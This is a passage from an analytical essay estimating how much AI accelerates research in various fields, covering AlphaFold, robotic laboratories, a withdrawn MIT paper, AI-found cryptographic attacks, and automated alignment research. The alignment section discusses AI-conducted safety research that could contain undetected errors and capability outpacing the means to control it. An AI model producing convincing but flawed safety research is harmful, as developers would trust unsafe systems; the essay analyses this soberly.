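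The studies conflict partly because of what each one compares. Sun and colleagues compare the field with a projection of its own past trend. The decline might have ended without AlphaFold, although papers that do not cite AlphaFold show no such change. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that have good predictions with proteins that have poor ones. These groups already differed in many ways before 2021, and the study's adjustments may not capture all the differences.

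The effects on later stages of research matter more for medicine. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. But researchers did not run noticeably more tests of drug-like molecules on these proteins, though the data are noisy and companies keep many of their tests private. Hill and Stein think drug developers first need to know what a protein does in disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

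AlphaFold made one scarce input almost free, and basic research that used it sped up by a factor of at most about 1.4, even assuming that none of the increase came from work shifted away from other proteins. Early drug research has not measurably sped up. The second estimate above assumes that better ideas will replace many tests, but the experience with AlphaFold suggests that researchers may have good reasons to keep running them.

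### Robotic laboratories and new materials

In materials science, AI can generate candidate materials far faster than laboratories can make them. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. The same year, Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders, AI models interpret X-ray measurements of the result, and software chooses the next recipe. The lab attempted 58 target materials in 17 days, and the team reported making 41. At that pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt each of GNoME's crystals once.

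Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions, and that the automated analysis had mistaken these for the predicted versions, in which each element has its own positions. The A-Lab team replied that it had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that people can analyse such measurements more carefully.

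The dispute matters more to an estimate of the speed-up than the 17 days. The laboratory tried about 3.4 targets a day by either account, but it made 41 new materials by one account and none by the other. Robots had sped up synthesis, but experts still had to judge what the robots had made.

Later laboratories have aimed for useful properties, which are easier to verify than novelty. In 2025, researchers at MIT described CRESt, a robotic system that explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months. It found a fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power density per dollar of pure palladium. This improvement was measured, but we can't tell from it how long a human team would have needed to find the catalyst.

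Reported speed-ups for robotic laboratories vary widely. The biomedical paper describes one laboratory that made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, and another that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than by hand. In a protein-engineering project, the best-case speed-up was 15- to 50-fold, but shipping delays and other waits reduced the actual speed-up to between one- and twofold. The paper also cites a projection that attributes about a twofold gain to robots and a five- to twentyfold gain to software that chooses more informative experiments. If that is right, much of the benefit of a robotic laboratory comes from better ideas about what to test.

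### The paper MIT disowned

For a few months, one study seemed to measure directly how AI ideas affect materials research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a PhD student at MIT, claimed that a large US company had introduced an AI tool to its scientists in random order. According to The Argument, the paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that AI automated 57% of "idea-generation tasks". Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported its findings.

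In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from a public archive. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy. The Argument calls the paper a fraud.

The 44% figure should have no weight in an estimate, and neither should later articles that repeat it. The paper's withdrawal is not evidence that the true effect is small. The paper was persuasive partly because it had the ideal design and gave precise answers to questions many people were asking. Outsiders could not check the company or the data, which was a reason for caution from the start.

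### Whether ideas or institutions set the pace

Amodei's forecast for biology relies on ideas that change how people do experiments. A better measuring tool can speed up thousands of later projects, and a better simulation can rule out drugs before a trial. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli, of Google DeepMind, similarly argues for AI that removes "root node" bottlenecks, problems on which many others depend. AlphaFold fits this description, and the rise in basic research on newly predicted proteins is evidence that it does.

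Many biologists reply that other things hold up their work. Blekhman lists grants that take 12 to 18 months from application to award, mouse colonies that take many months to breed, and approvals that universities handle one at a time. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, cites an estimate that US scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. Of the eight senior researchers consulted for the biomedical paper, seven thought its projected speed-ups for hypothesis generation were too high, and seven thought the same of those for running experiments.

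Some of these delays are easier to remove than others. A funder could decide to award grants in four weeks, and AI could take over much of the paperwork, but a study of ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to age. Shortages of data are harder to classify. Timmerman Report observes that AI work in drug discovery is concentrated where labelled data are plentiful, and that researchers often do not understand how what they can easily measure relates to what happens in patients. This is the problem of predictive validity again. More thinking about the same measurements may not solve it, and it may take new experiments on people.

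The two sides therefore disagree most about whether AI can learn enough from existing data to choose better targets. Phase II results could settle this. If AI-chosen targets doubled the success rate from 28% to 56%, comparing about 50 completed programmes that used them with about 50 that did not would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Phase II takes 3.6 years on average, so results from programmes that enter it now will not be available until about 2030.

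## Ranking fields by expected speed-up

A ranking of fields is useful only if every field is scored the same way. The one-page sheet below lists the steps of the method.

| Line | What to write down | How it affects the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Something outsiders can count | Decides which delays matter |
| Constraint | Share of project time that AI can speed up | Gives f |
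| Cost and delay of a test | Price, duration and queue | Belongs to the rest of the time, 1 − f |
| Serial depth | Steps that must wait, and the shortest time for each | Limits the speed-up |
| Selection | Number of tests that better choices would save | Gives t |
| Backlog | Years of results already within reach | Shows how long the pace could last |
| Limits on uptake | Laws, approvals, installation, readers' time | Count only if the measure requires people to use the result |

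The speed-up is then

S = 1 / (f/k + (1 − f)/t)

Here k is the factor by which AI speeds up its share of the work, after allowing for duplication, and t is the factor by which better ideas shorten the rest. If t = 1, the formula is Amdahl's law. Waiting time that nobody can shorten keeps t close to 1. The formula excludes the backlog, which the estimate should give separately in years.

Each input needs a low and a high value. For economics, with progress measured by empirical questions answered, the assumed ranges could be 0.4 to 0.7 for f, 10 to 100 for k, and 1 to 2 for t. Middle values of 0.55, 30 and 1.4 give a speed-up of 2.9. Changing one input at a time shows which ones affect the speed-up most.

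| Input changed | Speed-up at its low value | Speed-up at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| f (0.4 to 0.7) | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| t (1 to 2) | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| k (10 to 100) | 2.7 | 3.1 |

More evidence about k would hardly change this estimate. Setting all three inputs to their worst or best values at once gives a range of 1.6 to 6.4, which is too wide if the errors are independent, because they would rarely all be in the same direction. A better rule is to take the logarithm of each downward change, square it, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same for the upward changes. This gives a range of 1.9 to 4.8, or roughly 2 to 5. Someone who is too hopeful about f is probably too hopeful about t as well, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Fields whose ranges mostly overlap should share a rank.

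### Duraisamy's five bottlenecks

Duraisamy divides the obstacles to progress into five groups: deep intelligence; routine labour; experiments and data; infrastructure and capital; and verification and regulation. AI mainly helps with the first two, and with parts of the third and fifth. He guesses that intelligence and routine labour make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which limits the speed-up to tenfold. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times, because the industry still has to test prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets.

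His tenfold figure depends on how progress is measured. In 2026, famous problems in mathematics were solved at about 200 times the earlier rate, while new theories appeared hardly any faster. The figure also holds only if the other 10% of the work stays as slow as before, which would no longer be true if AI took over most of the checking too.

The division is a good way to estimate f. It is less useful for the other lines because it leaves out how well researchers choose among ideas and how many results are already within reach. Combining verification with regulation also hides a large difference between fields, since a proof checker can finish in seconds but regulatory review takes much longer. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic and accepts that the shares could change once AI crosses some threshold.

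### Scores for seven fields

| Field and measure | Test | Serial depth | Selection | Backlog | Limits on uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography: attacks confirmed | Hours if the attack runs, weeks of checking if not | Low | Good if the attack runs | Large | None for attacks, years for defences |
| AI alignment: measurable failures reduced | About half an hour on one chip | Low | Good on benchmarks | Unknown | Developers' choices |
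| Theoretical physics: consistent theories worked out | Hours to weeks of calculation | Medium | Fair | Large | Readers' time |
| Economics: empirical questions answered | Days with existing data, years for a trial | Low | Fair | Large where data exist | Access to private data |
| Particle physics: new particles or effects found | Years on a shared machine | High | Fair | Some, in recorded data | Money for new machines |
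| Fusion engineering: power delivered to a grid | Years to build and run a device | High | Fair, with simulation | Small | Licensing and construction |
| Philosophy: questions settled | None | Low | Unknown | Unknown | Readers' time |

The next table converts these entries to numbers, with k between 10 and 100 throughout. The inputs are judgments, which draw on recent experiments for cryptography and alignment and mostly on how researchers work for the other fields.

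| Field | f | t | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 0.85–0.98 | 1–2 | 5 to 25 |
| AI alignment, measurable failures | 0.8–0.95 | 1–2 | 5 to 15 |
| Theoretical physics | 0.75–0.95 | 1–1.5 | 4 to 15 |
| Economics | 0.4–0.7 | 1–2 | 2 to 5 |
| Particle physics | 0.1–0.3 | 1–2 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Fusion engineering | 0.1–0.3 | 1–1.5 | 1.2 to 2 |
| Philosophy | – | – | No estimate |

The top three fields are effectively tied, and so are particle physics and fusion.

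The score for theoretical physics depends on counting consistent theories, whether or not they are true. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which their AI system Denario found, on its own, the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of "ghosts", a kind of unphysical behaviour. But physicists already have whole families of gravity theories and need observations to choose between them. If the score counted only confirmed theories, the field would drop to near particle physics in the ranking.

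### Cryptography

Cryptographers design methods for protecting data and look for attacks on them. Searching for attacks on a published method requires no laboratory, so it resembles mathematics.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview found, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The first was on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Claude found an attack that cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The second was on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. This attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far from practical.

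The AES attack took much longer to check than the HAWK attack. The 60 hours for HAWK included verification, because the attack runs on a computer and anyone can see whether it recovers the key. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident in it. Nobody knows how long human experts would have needed to find each attack. If it were a year, the speed-up would be about 150 for HAWK and about 11 for AES, where finding and checking the attack would have taken 52 + 4 weeks instead of 1 + 4. The range of 5 to 25 in the table assumes that people will need to check most attacks.

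The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), gives a reason to expect a large backlog. The HAWK attack used tools that experts already knew but applied them more thoroughly. Green thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for us to be certain that no good attacks remain. He expects slower progress against ciphers like AES, because their messy structure gives mathematicians less to work with.

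Events in December fit Green's view. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics and are as old as the methods, so they could have been found earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use.

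The announcement is not enough to estimate a speed-up, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing. They also have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would suggest that few easy ones remain.

The speed-up is far smaller if we measure it by how many systems are safe. Organisations have to replace vulnerable algorithms with *post-quantum* ones, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a US executive order moved the federal deadline for this from 2035 to 2030. Counting from 2026, this shortens the planned transition from nine years to four, a 2.25-fold speed-up that comes from an order rather than better ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems by mid-2027.

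The new standards may themselves need replacing. On November 30, Anthropic published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. It is not a practical threat, because the attack would need quantum computing of "astronomical proportions", according to Goldwasser (2026) in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. But a field that speeds up attacks tenfold will keep giving organisations reasons to change algorithms, so they will need systems that make this easy.

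### AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Some failures are easy to measure. For example, a benchmark can test whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten well-characterized alignment failures to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed none of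 the gap on even one benchmark scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most gains held up in open-ended audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours preparing training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

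Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model use, not counting chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The result is good evidence that trying many ideas cheaply works here, but weaker evidence that the agents have better ideas. On one failure, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach.

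Several obstacles make it doubtful that research on less measurable questions will progress as quickly. One is that tests can take longer. If five agents try 150 methods, each agent goes through about 30 rounds, which fit into two days if training takes half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. If each test took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days, and a more capable agent could shorten that only by needing fewer rounds. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

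Other questions, such as how to supervise a system that understands its work better than its supervisors do, have no reliable test of any length. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that AI research on such questions could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, even if the AI doing the research was not trying to deceive anyone. Selection is also weak, since the best model in TASTE agreed with researchers about safety proposals only 60% of the time.

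Some of these questions can become measurable. Once people have seen a failure a few times, they can build a test for it, and agents can then work on it as they did on the ten. Chen and colleagues suggest automating that step and training models to predict failures nobody has seen yet. Questions that leave visible evidence will probably speed up after a delay, while the supervision questions will probably speed up much less until someone finds a way to check the answers.

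A safe system needs both kinds of work, so the slower kind limits the total speed-up. If each takes half of the time, and measurable work goes 20 times faster while the rest goes 1.5 times faster, alignment research as a whole goes only 2.8 times faster.

### Philosophy, where nothing checks the answer

Philosophy is hard to rank because the definitions used so far require a rate of discovery, and philosophers do not agree on which questions they have settled. Otherwise the field should count as insight-limited, since philosophers need almost nothing but ideas, and an AI company could produce a million new arguments about free will in a month.

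In philosophy, nobody can measure r, the correlation between a judge's scores and the truth, because there is no result to compare the scores with. Philosophers can measure how much judges agree, but judges from the same tradition may share its mistakes, just as copies of one model may share theirs. Generating more arguments would then make the winning argument more persuasive, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

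Some work in philosophy can be checked. A computer can test whether a formal argument is valid, and readers can often recognise a counterexample immediately. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper from 1963 convinced most philosophers that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. AI could greatly speed up this kind of work by finding gaps in arguments and cases that a definition gets wrong. An estimate for philosophy should therefore give a range for the speed-up in finding errors, but no figure for the speed-up in settling questions.

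### Common errors

A benchmark shows that people can easily check one task, but not that the field is short of ideas. Protein structure prediction had an excellent benchmark, and AI did very well on it, but early drug research has not measurably sped up. A benchmark may also depend on experimental data that another field does not have. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* reports that the data behind AlphaFold cost about $20 billion to produce.

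A field treated as uniform can rank high or low depending on which part of its work is considered. Jimenez and colleagues list particle physics among the fields that AI may transform, because it relies on data and simulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list it among those that will speed up less, because its experiments are slow and expensive. Both can be right. Physicists may soon analyse existing collision data many times faster, but they can't detect a particle too heavy for today's colliders to produce until someone builds a larger collider.

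A ranking also goes wrong if it ignores *spillovers*, where progress in one field changes the inputs of another. Suppose that f is 0.2 in particle physics, k is 100 and t is 1. The speed-up with today's instruments is then only 1.25. If theorists design a detector that collects useful data three times as fast, and data collection takes up three-quarters of the remaining time, the speed-up rises to 2.5.

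However, spillovers often arrive late. Quanta Magazine describes how the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues spent months trying to design a quantum experiment. Krenn's program Melvin then found a design overnight, but making the experiment work took four more years. If the group would otherwise have needed another year of thinking, Melvin shortened the project from five years to four.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

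Suppose that attackers need ten years of thinking to break a widely used cipher, and that defenders need one year to design a replacement and five years to install it. If both start today, the replacement is in place four years before the cipher is broken. If AI makes thinking ten times faster for both sides, the attackers break the cipher after one year, but the replacement isn't in place until 5.1 years. The defenders lose their lead because most of their work is installation, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

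The same can happen with capability and safety. If a dangerous capability is six years away and the means to control it are three years away, developers will have the controls three years before they need them. But if capability research speeds up fivefold and the relevant safety research only 1.5-fold, the capability will arrive in 1.2 years and the controls in two.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this unevenness to be a general problem. They think AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields with slow experiments, and that human decisions and institutions will lag behind all of them. To illustrate this, they imagine a century of technological change in which people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. In another version, the last century runs ten times faster, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in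 the Cuban missile crisis. They want governments to prepare because there may be no time for trial and error, though they don't argue that rapid progress would be worse overall.

Goldwasser, who was not replying to them, sees early attacks as an opportunity. People trust cryptographic systems that have survived attempts to break them, so better attacks lead to stronger systems. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Green also thinks the timing is convenient, because AI has become good at finding attacks while organisations are already changing algorithms.

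Her argument is strong where defenders find the weakness first and can install a fix quickly. In Britain, about 70% of internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and many people will get it through automatic updates. Her argument is weaker for data that someone has already copied, because a new algorithm cannot protect those copies, however soon it arrives. In a December advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

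The useful comparison for planning is therefore between the date when someone else is likely to find the attack and the date when the last important system will have its defence. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests the first date may be close. Funders who cannot change the first date can still bring the second forward by paying for installation and slow safety tests before the need is obvious.
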